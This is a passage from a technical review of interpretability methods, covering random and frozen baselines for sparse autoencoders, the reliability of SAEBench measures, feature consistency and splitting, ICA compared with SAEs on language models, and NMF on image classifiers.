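| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three measures. The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen version, which did worse at probing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse at editing.

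The soft-frozen version is also not fully random. Its limit allows training to move an atom from its random starting direction r to 0.8r + 0.6v, where v is any unit vector perpendicular to r. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature, but a soft-frozen atom can reach about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out accurate atoms, but atoms can still point partly towards features.

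Their follow-up suggests that this freedom matters. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which still lets an atom reach a cosine of about 0.3 with a feature, explained variance was 0.69. With the atoms frozen at the same kind of random start, it was 0.43. The frozen decoder in the table scored higher, at 0.57, because its atoms were drawn at random from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they favoured the high-variance directions that PCA would find.

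Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the better control for these two measures. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, and its accuracy when probing with one latent was significantly lower, though still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this above-chance accuracy to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of random latents, a few will track any given concept by chance.

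Some gaps are too small to interpret, such as the 0.03 difference between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE in probing with one latent. Chanin calculated that the smallest reliable difference between two single runs on this test is 0.035. With five latents the gap is 0.05, well above the threshold of 0.012. These thresholds account for noise in the evaluation but not for differences between training runs. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. These comparisons covered both language models, three layers and two SAE designs, with only three training runs per version.

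The results on Llama 3 8B show a different problem with the editing test. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended attribute and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.53, and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. One frozen JumpReLU SAE reconstructed none of the variance and still scored 0.485. On this layer the trained SAE barely improved on doing nothing, so the test could not have separated it from a random baseline.

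These experiments support the conclusion that an SAE can score well on the standard measures even when its atoms are severely restricted, so a good score is not evidence that the atoms are features. They do not support the broader claim that SAEs do no better than random. Korznikov and colleagues describe the work as a criticism of evaluation methods and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design.

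### Random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies kept the original token embeddings and others had random ones. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

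To produce the interpretability score, a language model used a latent's description to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activated the latent. The scores were similar for trained and random transformers, and both were far from the noise control. Explained variance and other standard measures were also broadly similar for the trained and random transformers.

How can a network that has learned nothing produce interpretable latents? One possibility is that the structure comes from the text. Even with random embeddings, the word "cat" has the same vector each time it appears, and a latent that detects this vector is easy to describe. Random layers need not destroy such structure. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Ds, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

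Wx = (WD)s

which has the same sparse code with different atoms. Heap and colleagues also ran a small example in which sparse structure survived a random network with ReLUs, and may even have become sharper. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create some of it.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the latents of trained and random models, in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, because many latents responded to only one token or a few. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference, since a latent that fires only on the word "cat" is easy to describe accurately whether or not the network has learned anything about cats.

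### Testing the benchmarks

Random baselines can show that a measure is too easy to score well on. Chanin also tested whether the measures in SAEBench give higher scores to SAEs that are known to be better. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, on artificial data with 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies. Chanin then compared the SAEs' benchmark scores with how well they had recovered the features.

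Sparse probing did reasonably well on tasks involving features common enough for the SAEs to learn. Its scores mostly rose with the accuracy of the atoms (rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87), but they stopped distinguishing between SAEs long before the SAEs were perfect. When the probe could use 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine between their atoms and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This may partly explain why restricted SAEs can look so good on real networks.

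Two other measures, both of which failed, remove the latents most closely associated with a concept and then check how this affects classifiers trained on the activations. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) gives an SAE a high score if the removal harms the classifier for one class, such as a profession, but not those for related classes. Its standard version, which removes ten latents, had no correlation with the accuracy of the atoms. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between profession and gender, and gives an SAE a high score if removing latents corrects the classifier. On the standard version of SCR, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions and strengths. When the test removed 500 latents, SAEs with more accurate atoms tended to get lower scores.

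The same fault appeared on Gemma 2 2B. When 500 latents were removed, SAEs scored worse on both measures as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from concept-removal tests, so it may be weaker than it looks.

### Training the same SAE twice

If an SAE finds the features a network uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only their random starting weights.

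The researchers matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the atoms. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

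Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight. These unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings, so a single training run can miss interpretable latents. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1.

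Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. On a real model, SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, although TopK was the best design on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

Low overlap between SAEs has more than one possible explanation. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local optima of the training loss, and conclude that an SAE divides up the activations usefully but does not provide a universal list of features. Two SAEs can also learn the same plane but different axes within it, especially if two features nearly always occur together, so that atoms 50 degrees apart would count as unmatched. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues that supports this second explanation.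 In that work, the latents that changed from seed to seed contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. Such a subspace may be a real finding even when none of its individual latents is.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured how consistency depends on the amount of training data by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's standard was 2%, 17% and 29%. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full run, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that individual latents have settled. Even the 29% may be too high, because in two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, the latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights.

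SAEs trained from the same random seed can look more consistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose cite a study that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models. They later learned that all the SAEs in the collection the study used had the same seed, and they suspect that the matches depended on this.

### Feature splitting

The latents also change with the size of the dictionary. As an SAE grows, more specific latents can replace a general one, which is called feature splitting. If splitting never stopped, there would be no correct dictionary, and dictionaries would differ only in how coarse or fine their latents are.

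In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that feature splitting is a stage SAEs pass through as they gain latents. For example, an SAE might have only one latent available for a general feature, "pet", and two specific ones, "dog" and "cat". That latent learns "pet" with a little of "dog" and "cat" mixed in, and it fires on every pet. With two latents, the lowest-loss solution is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general latent disappears. With three, the SAE can represent each feature separately, and the general latent returns.

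They found this pattern for words that begin with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words on which the latent that best matches the letter fires.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those words instead. Each of their atoms still contained some of the direction for "a".

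However, the SAEs differed in the number of active latents as well as in dictionary size. The two smaller SAEs used 32 latents per input, and the largest used 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. Absorption has a similar cause.

### The recovery principle

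The theory behind this prediction starts from the usual model, in which every activation is a sparse, non-negative sum of fixed directions. Peng and colleagues call the true features atomic. Their recovery principle describes what happens when the dictionary is too small to hold them all. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features outside the m most common. A dictionary with m atoms recovers feature i if

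pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary keeps the common features it already had and adds rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the number of features certain to be recovered grows only with √m, so a dictionary 32 times larger guarantees fewer than six times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than this minimum.

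The theorem also has demanding conditions. Any two features must sometimes occur apart, the dictionary must use the right number of active features per input, and its error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The SAEs trained by Korznikov and colleagues failed the last condition, so the theorem did not apply to them. They had as many latents as there were features, so T(m) and the lowest possible error were both zero, but they left 29% of the variance unexplained. They did recover the most common features first, as the principle would suggest, but they recovered only a small fraction of the features.

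Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 latents matched an atom in each of the five larger SAEs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the researchers matched latents by when they were active instead of by the direction of their atoms, the share was 60% for one model and 66% for the other. More common features were more likely to reappear.

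The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features common to both. Between pairs of data sets, including one made from Wikipedia and one without it, SAEs shared 26–59% of their atoms, while PCA shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Similar data alone therefore does not explain the overlap, but PCA is a weaker baseline here than ICA would have been. When several principal components have nearly equal variances, a small change in the data can rotate them, which would break the matches even if the underlying features were the same.

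The third prediction is that a large enough SAE will contain both general features and their specific versions. The test used three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, geographical places and biological species. At every level of each hierarchy, the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents matched the labels best on average. These SAEs also had the most active latents per input, so the test does not separate the effect of size from that of sparsity.

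These results do not necessarily contradict Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, because the two studies count different things. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 atoms, or 2% of the largest dictionary. The other 98% could vary from run to run without affecting Peng and colleagues' test. Peng and colleagues also compared a small SAE with a large one, which gives many more candidates for each match, and they required agreement in either the atoms or the activity, whereas Paulo and Belrose required it in both the encoder and the atoms. A consistent core of common features and an unstable collection of rarer ones would fit both sets of results. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the internal layers of a language model, which Paulo and Belrose studied.

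### From a controlled test to a real feature

Controls are better at ruling out bad evidence than at confirming good features. If a random baseline scores high on a metric, an equally high score is not evidence for a trained SAE. But an SAE can beat every random baseline and still have wrong atoms. For example, the atom "pet plus dog" is far from random, has an obvious meaning and may reappear in every run with the same settings, but it mixes two features.

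*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for latents in an SAE on Pythia-70M that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. With thousands of latents, some will seem to track sentiment by chance. The study therefore gave each of the 512 most active latents an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff. The knockoffs had approximately the same correlations as the real latents but no information of their own about the labels. A classifier could use both, and a latent passed if the classifier relied on it much more than on its knockoff. The method selected 129 latents, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

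The test does not support Enkhbayar's description of the other three-quarters as noise or spurious correlations. A latent for medical vocabulary should fail a test about film reviews even if it is real. Passing the test also does not show that the language model uses the latent, because the labels come from people and the test never intervenes in the model. The guarantee about false discoveries assumes the latents are Gaussian, which is a poor description of values that are often exactly zero.

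Showing that a network uses a feature requires changing the feature and observing the network's behaviour, and the editing results on Llama 3 8B show that such tests also need a baseline. A convincing case for a single latent would combine a predicted effect on the model's output, a comparison with random or restricted atoms, and a match in independently trained SAEs. A missing match would not always count against the feature, because matching atoms relies on the axis assumption, as do the artificial data sets and the recovery principle. If a network stores a property along a curve, two SAEs can place their atoms at different points on it, and a low overlap would then reflect the method more than the network.

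## ICA compared with sparse autoencoders in language models

Random atoms are a weak baseline for an SAE. ICA is stronger because, like an SAE, it learns its directions from the activations, though it can return at most one direction per dimension. Before anyone compared the two methods on language models, researchers had used ICA on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context.

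### Word embeddings

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran FastICA on 300-dimensional embeddings. One component was strongest for words such as "cars", another for Italian words, and "ferrari" was high on both. To test such components, they added an unrelated word to the five strongest words on each, then divided that word's average distance from the five by the average distance among the five. The ratio was 1.57 for ICA, 1.26 for varimax (an older way of rotating PCA axes) and 1.13 for PCA.

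Similar components appear in different languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages and used translated words only to match components across languages. Components for first names, ships, plants and meals appeared in all seven. They then used the matched components to translate English words into five languages. The first guess was right 19% of the time, compared with 1% for PCA and 85% for a linear map fitted to known translations. The shared components therefore capture only part of what the embeddings have in common. When the researchers stretched and rotated each language's embeddings at random, ICA stayed at 19%, as expected of a method that starts by whitening, while one of the two supervised methods fell from 85% to 19%.

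In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test*, Musil and Mareček (2022) asked people and language models to find the intruder among five words, four from one end of a component and one from elsewhere. People found it in 42% of the questions based on ICA components and 31% of those based on the embeddings' own coordinates. Guessing would give 20%. GPT-3.5 found it in 46% of the questions for ICA, 28% for the coordinates and 27% for PCA.

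The ICA scores understate how interpretable the components are, because about 360 of the 512 components had their strongest words at one end only. If every component had a meaning at just one end, people who always recognised it and guessed at the other end would score 60%. Multiplying words' strengths on two components also gave sensible results. For example, multiplying "sound" by "animals" picked out "growl", "barking" and "purr". Other components reflected the training text more than any general scheme of meaning. One, learned from news articles, grouped the surnames of famous people called David.

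The components ICA finds are only approximately independent. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) measured the dependence that remains after ICA and found that strongly dependent components tend to have related meanings. Components can therefore be interpretable without being fully independent.

### The 2023 comparison

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues compared SAEs with ICA, PCA, random directions and the neuron basis on Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Their main SAEs used an L1 penalty and had 1,024 atoms. They scored 150 features from each method using the automated interpretability procedure that Bills and colleagues had introduced. They measured each feature's activity on 50,000 fragments of web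 text, each 64 tokens long, and GPT-4 described the feature from five of the 20 fragments where it was most active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on ten new fragments, five with high activity and five chosen at random.

SAEs scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the gap narrowed in later layers. SAEs and ICA were comparable in layer 4, and in the last layer SAEs were barely ahead of the baselines. ICA was the best of the alternatives. SAEs with fewer atoms than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so the SAEs' lead did not depend on an overcomplete dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues also tested how many features they had to edit to change the name the model predicted at the end of a sentence. This took fewer edits with SAEs than with PCA, but the experiment did not include ICA.

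The choice of fragments can change the ranking. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an earlier report from the same project, used the same mixture of high-activity and random fragments on layer 2 of the residual stream, and SAE latents scored no higher on average than the neuron basis. When the researchers scored the two kinds of fragment separately, the SAE beat every baseline on both.

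Suppose, for example, that a direction has activities of 9, 7, 8 and 8 on four tokens from a passage full of numbers, and 1, 0, 0 and 1 on four tokens from a random passage. Given the description "numbers", GPT-3.5 predicts 8 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second. The correlation across all eight tokens is 0.99, although the predictions explain none of the variation within either passage. Several directions in the neuron basis stayed high throughout a fragment in this way. Cunningham and colleagues kept the mixture as their main measure but also repeated the test with random fragments alone. Scores fell for every method, but the SAEs still scored higher than the other methods, especially in the early layers.

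### Was the ICA baseline a fair one?

Cunningham and colleagues trained the SAEs on 5 to 50 million activations and used as many for PCA, but they fitted ICA to only about 4 million from the residual stream and 1 million from the MLP layers. They later explained that they had found no working ICA program for GPUs and had used a standard one that ran on CPUs. They estimated that the SAEs had 10 to 50 times as much data as ICA as a result.

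In the earlier report, ICA components from an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons were no more interpretable than the neurons themselves. But the report used only about 65,000 activations for ICA, or 32 per dimension. FastICA succeeded on photographs with 2n² samples, which would be about 8 million for this layer. The poor result may therefore be weak evidence against ICA.

The scoring method could also have put ICA at a disadvantage. The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so its meaningful side may be the negative one. In that case, GPT-4 receives fragments from the wrong side unless someone flips the sign first.

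SAE latents also have a learned threshold that removes weak activity. The earlier report tested whether this threshold explained their better results in the MLP layer. Without it, SAE directions still did better than neurons and random directions on the mixed fragments, but they became almost useless for predicting activity on random fragments. Adding a threshold to the neurons and random directions made little difference. The report did not test ICA with a threshold.

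### Making FastICA work on language models

Liu and Han argue that researchers have underestimated ICA because standard programs are unreliable on language models. They were motivated by the amount of data needed to train SAEs. Each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Liu and Han's method, ICA Lens, uses one million activations per layer. They applied it to the token embeddings and residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

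FastICA has two problems on these activations. A few tokens have extremely large activations, which distort the whitening step, and a few components keep moving long after the rest have settled. ICA Lens makes three changes:

1. Row normalisation divides each activation by its length before centring and whitening.
2. A relaxed convergence rule accepts a layer when 95% of its components have stopped moving, and marks the others as unstable. The standard rule requires all of them to stop.
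3. If a layer still fails, the program halves the number of components and tries again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed before any reduction in the number of components.

| Activations | Standard FastICA | With row normalisation | With row normalisation and the relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
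| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and reduced the total number of iterations by about a fifth. But convergence doesn't guarantee that the components are reliable. In the first row, nine layers were accepted with only 1,000 activations, which is far too few to reliably estimate 768 components, one for each dimension of GPT-2's residual stream. With so little data, many directions look non-Gaussian by chance, and FastICA can converge to those. Fitting ICA to two separate samples of text and comparing the components would be a better test of reliability.

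Row normalisation also makes the measured strength of one feature depend on whether others are present. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1 when present. The activation is (1, 0) when the first occurs alone and (1, 1) when both occur. Normalisation leaves (1, 0) unchanged but turns (1, 1) into (0.71, 0.71), so the first feature's measured strength falls from 1 to 0.71 when the second is present. Features that were independent become slightly dependent, and the activation is no longer a simple sum of features, as in the axis assumption.

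The third change seems to have been needed often in Gemma. Liu and Han's random sample included 47 components from its residual stream, and none was numbered above 890, although a full set would run to 2,303. Those layers probably had at most half the possible components. Later releases, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* and *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, have full sets in every layer, but these runs stopped after a fixed 50 iterations for Gemma and 20 for GPT-2. In the paper, the GPT-2 runs with both changes averaged about 230 iterations per layer. The paper's results may not carry over to the new components.

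### Reading and writing directions

Liu and Han found that ICA directions are more non-Gaussian than SAE directions. This is partly because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. They also compared different kinds of direction, measuring the kurtosis of ICA's reading directions but of the SAEs' writing directions. A component's reading direction is used to measure its strength in an activation, and its writing direction is the atom it adds to the reconstruction. The two differ when atoms overlap.

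The cat and car example shows how much this can matter. Their atoms have a cosine of 0.8, and their strengths are independent with an excess kurtosis of 3. ICA's reading direction for cat is perpendicular to the car atom, so it measures the cat strength alone and has an excess kurtosis of 3. Projecting onto the cat atom itself gives the cat strength plus 0.8 times the car strength. The excess kurtosis is then

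3(1 + 0.8⁴) / (1 + 0.8²)² ≈ 1.6

The dictionary is correct in both cases, but its kurtosis almost halves when measured along the writing direction. A fair comparison would use the SAE's encoder directions, or use writing directions for both methods. The gap between SAE directions and random ones is more informative, because SAE training does not optimize for high kurtosis.

### How much context a component needs

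A component can be non-Gaussian because it responds to a single word or to a rare kind of passage. To tell these cases apart, Liu and Han introduced the effective receptive field (ERF), the number of tokens the model must process before a component responds.

For each component, they found the token with the strongest score, positive or negative, and collected other tokens with the same sign and at least half that strength. This usually gave about 20 examples. They then ran the model on each example's last token alone, then on its last two, and so on up to 11. A component counted as recovered when it had the right sign and was among the 15 strongest at that token. The ERF is the average number of tokens needed to recover the component.

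Most components in the early layers had an ERF close to 1. Later layers had more components that depended on context, but still had many that responded to a single token. Components with the largest ERFs were often most common in the middle layers. The 15-component cutoff is stricter for a model with more components, so small differences between models mean little. Cutting the text also moves the token closer to the start of the input, which can itself change the activation.

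Components with higher kurtosis tended to have smaller ERFs in all three models, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. This may help explain why features with higher kurtosis had slightly higher interpretability scores in the 2023 study. A component that fires on one word has high kurtosis and is easy to describe from a few examples. If so, the scores partly reflect how simple a feature is, which would fit the high scores that Heap and colleagues found for single-token latents in random transformers. Liu and Han did not measure the ERF of SAE latents, so their results do not show which method finds more context-dependent features.

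### The audit of 150 components

Liu and Han then tested whether people could interpret the components. They drew 50 at random from each model, leaving out unstable ones, and experts labelled the side of each component with the strongest score. The experts labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low, and found no clear meaning for the remaining 8. The most common type of label was a word or group of similar words, which described 54 components. Another 33 components were labelled as phrases, and others as spelling, sentence structure, topics or repetition over long distances.

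The experts had to test each label on sentences they wrote themselves. One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on a sentence that began "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up" and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about waiting for guests before dinner. A second expert then wrote new test sentences for all 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 of the labels supported and 6 partly supported.

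These tests make it unlikely that the labels are simply invented, but they do not show that ICA is better than anything else. The experts in the audit did not label random directions, PCA components, neurons or SAE latents for comparison, so the 85% success rate is hard to interpret. Musil and Mareček's smaller test is stronger in this respect, because the same annotators also judged the embeddings' own coordinates. The audit's two judgements were also not independent, because the second expert saw the original label before testing it.

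In the full list of labels for the ICA components, six of the eight components without a clear meaning had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, compared with only one of the 127 with high-confidence labels. This supports the idea that non-Gaussian directions are easier to interpret. However, the experts' software displayed each component's kurtosis, which could have influenced their confidence.

Many of the labelled components had an excess kurtosis in the tens or hundreds, whereas a feature's direction reached only about 0.5 in the earlier example of heavy superposition. The components that ICA finds in these models must therefore stand out much more than the features in that example, because they are either stronger or subject to less interference. The audit cannot show how many weaker features ICA missed.

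Liu and Han also followed the word "bank" through a paragraph about a financial bank and a river bank. Its token embedding is the same each time, but in later layers of GPT-2 the components differed with the context. In one case, "bank" meant a river bank, but the financial components were active. The word followed a mention of "counters, accounts, and vaults", and the words that settled its meaning came later. A label based on the whole sentence would have made this activation look like a mistake.

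### Sparse probing

Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench. For sparse probing, they used eight data sets and two layers of each model. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently beat PCA. It also beat ITDA, a method that builds a dictionary with little training. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ICA outperformed Matryoshka SAEs restricted to their smaller groups of latents.

SAEBench is designed for non-negative latents, so Liu and Han split each ICA component into two entries, one for its positive values and one for the size of its negative values. The split keeps positive and negative values from cancelling when the test averages each entry over a whole text. For example, a component with scores of 3 and −3 on two tokens averages 0, but its two entries average 1.5 each.

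Splitting doubles the number of entries the classifier can choose from, but not the number of directions. A full set of 768 components in GPT-2 becomes 1,536 entries that still lie along 768 lines. PCA components were also split, so splitting does not explain ICA's lead over PCA. Splitting also does not give ICA more entries than the SAEs. The public SAE for Gemma has about 16,000 latents, compared with at most 4,608 entries for ICA. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that tracks a concept by luck, so ICA did well despite its smaller size.

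ICA matches an SAE on this test, but this is modest evidence because the frozen-decoder baseline nearly matches one too. ICA's lead over PCA is more useful evidence, since both methods have at most one component per dimension and neither has an encoder with thresholds.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), one of the measures that Chanin tested, removes the N latents most closely associated with one class, such as world news, and compares the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others. The score is

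TPP = (fall in the target class's score) − (average fall in the other classes' scores)

If removing the latents for world news lowers the world news classifier's accuracy by 0.25 and the other classifiers' accuracy by 0.05 on average, the TPP score is 0.20.

ICA beat the public SAEs when N, the number of entries removed, was small or moderate. Removing a few ICA components strongly affected the target class and had little effect on the others. As N grew, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook ICA. *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, the project's web page, attributes this to the small number of ICA components. At N = 500, the test removes about a third of the 1,536 ICA entries for GPT-2, which inevitably damages other classes, but less than 2% of the latents in the public GPT-2 SAE.

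Removing N SAE latents is therefore not necessarily as large an intervention as removing N ICA components. If an SAE splits a concept into many specific latents, removing ten of them may leave most of the concept in place, while ten ICA components may contain nearly all of it. A fairer comparison would measure how much of the target concept each method can remove when both do the same damage to the other classes.

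The choice of SAEs also favoured ICA. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best TPP scores of seven designs at L0 values from 20 to 200. Liu and Han included Matryoshka SAEs in one probing comparison but not in the TPP test. Their result shows that ICA has an advantage over ordinary public SAEs, but ICA has not yet been compared with the strongest SAE design for this test.

Liu and Han themselves acknowledge Chanin's doubts about TPP and advise against relying on it alone.

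### Do the methods find the same directions?

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE atom in the same layer with the highest absolute cosine, this time using writing directions for both methods. Among the audited components, the median of these cosines was 0.44 in GPT-2, 0.43 in Gemma and 0.42 in Qwen. These values are well below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match between two SAEs, but well above chance. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 16,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given component.

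The lowest match among Gemma's audited components was also 0.09, so that component had no meaningful counterpart in the SAE. The highest was 0.73, for a component that responds to stories about women. The matching SAE latent had a public label about encouragement and positive statements, and the ICA component helped Liu and Han find that this label was probably wrong. The latent's activity was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's interests, 77 when they changed the subject to a man, and 41 for a man with stereotypically male interests.

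An ICA component and an SAE latent can behave very similarly even when the cosine between their directions is only moderate. In GPT-2, the ICA component for "after" has a cosine of only 0.44 with its nearest SAE atom, but on the token where the component was strongest, the matching latent was the most active in the whole SAE. One possible explanation is that either the SAE's atom or ICA's includes parts of other features that often occur with "after", but the cosine alone is not enough to tell which atom is cleaner.

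Liu and Han also compared the two methods token by token on a sentence about a visit to a bank. SAE latents mostly fired on one token or a short span, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash". Liu and Han suggest that ICA captures broader context. But an SAE sets weak activity to zero and ICA does not, which could explain part of the difference. Applying a threshold to the ICA scores would test this.

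### What remains of the 2023 result

ICA Lens weakens the 2023 study as evidence of how well ICA can perform. With suitable preprocessing, FastICA converges on most layers of GPT-2, and its components are competitive with public SAEs on some of the tests used to justify SAEs. Researchers can therefore get useful directions for a first look at a layer without training an SAE.

The interpretability scores still stand because Liu and Han did not repeat that experiment. They used different models, and human experts wrote the labels. A better ICA fit might close the gap in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but testing this directly would require giving both methods the same activations and scoring their features in the same way, including the choice of sign and threshold.

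ICA can find at most one component per dimension, however much data it is given. The 2023 team therefore doubted that more data would help much, because ICA would still have too few components to include rare features. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 12 million live latents. Even if many of them are redundant or wrong, a few thousand ICA components could not cover the same range of specific concepts. Liu and Han accept this and present ICA as a complement to SAEs.

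Whether ICA components are useful for controlling a model is still open. TPP measures changes in the results of classifiers trained on the activations, and these results can change without affecting the text the model writes. *Future projects*, a list of open questions on the ICA Lens site, includes steering as still to be tested.

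## NMF applied to vision and language models

NMF has been applied to neural networks for longer than ICA has been applied to language models, and much of that work is on images. Many layers of an image classifier end in a ReLU, so their activations are nonnegative, as NMF requires. These layers also produce a separate activation for each position in an image, so plotting an atom's strength at every position gives a heat map of where the atom is present.

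### Image classifiers

In 2018, Edo Collins and colleagues introduced Deep Feature Factorization. They ran a classifier on a small set of related images and stacked the activations from every position in every image into one matrix. With only a few atoms, NMF picked out the same object or part across the set. They compared the atoms' heat maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. This comparison tests whether atoms match visible parts, but not whether they help anyone understand the classifier.

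*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an interactive article by Chris Olah and colleagues from the same year, factorised the activations from a single image. Each atom was a group of neurons that fired in the same places, so a reader could look at a handful of groups instead of hundreds of neurons. The article showed what each group responded to and how it affected the classification, but reported no experiment with users. Because the groups came from one image, another image would need a new factorisation.

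CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a separate dictionary for each class from crops of that class's images. Fel's team asked people to study CRAFT's explanations and then predict the classifier's decisions on new images. The explanations significantly improved participants' predictions in two of three scenarios.

An explanation can look sensible but omit what the classifier relies on. *FACE* (2025) tested for this by replacing ResNet-34's activations with NMF reconstructions, using images the classifier had labelled correctly. With CRAFT's reconstructions, it still labelled only 40% of the "Train" images correctly. NMF minimises squared error, which weights errors in all directions equally, but a small error along a direction that separates two classes can change the label. *FACE*'s method adds a penalty for changing the classifier's predictions, which sometimes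 makes the reconstruction slightly worse.

"Train" was an unusually bad case. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) compared NMF methods on 500 ImageNet classes in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, using the same classifier design and number of atoms for every method. They also ranked the atoms by importance. The insertion score measures how well adding the top atoms restores the prediction, and the deletion score measures how much the prediction worsens when they are removed.

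| Method | Predictions preserved | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
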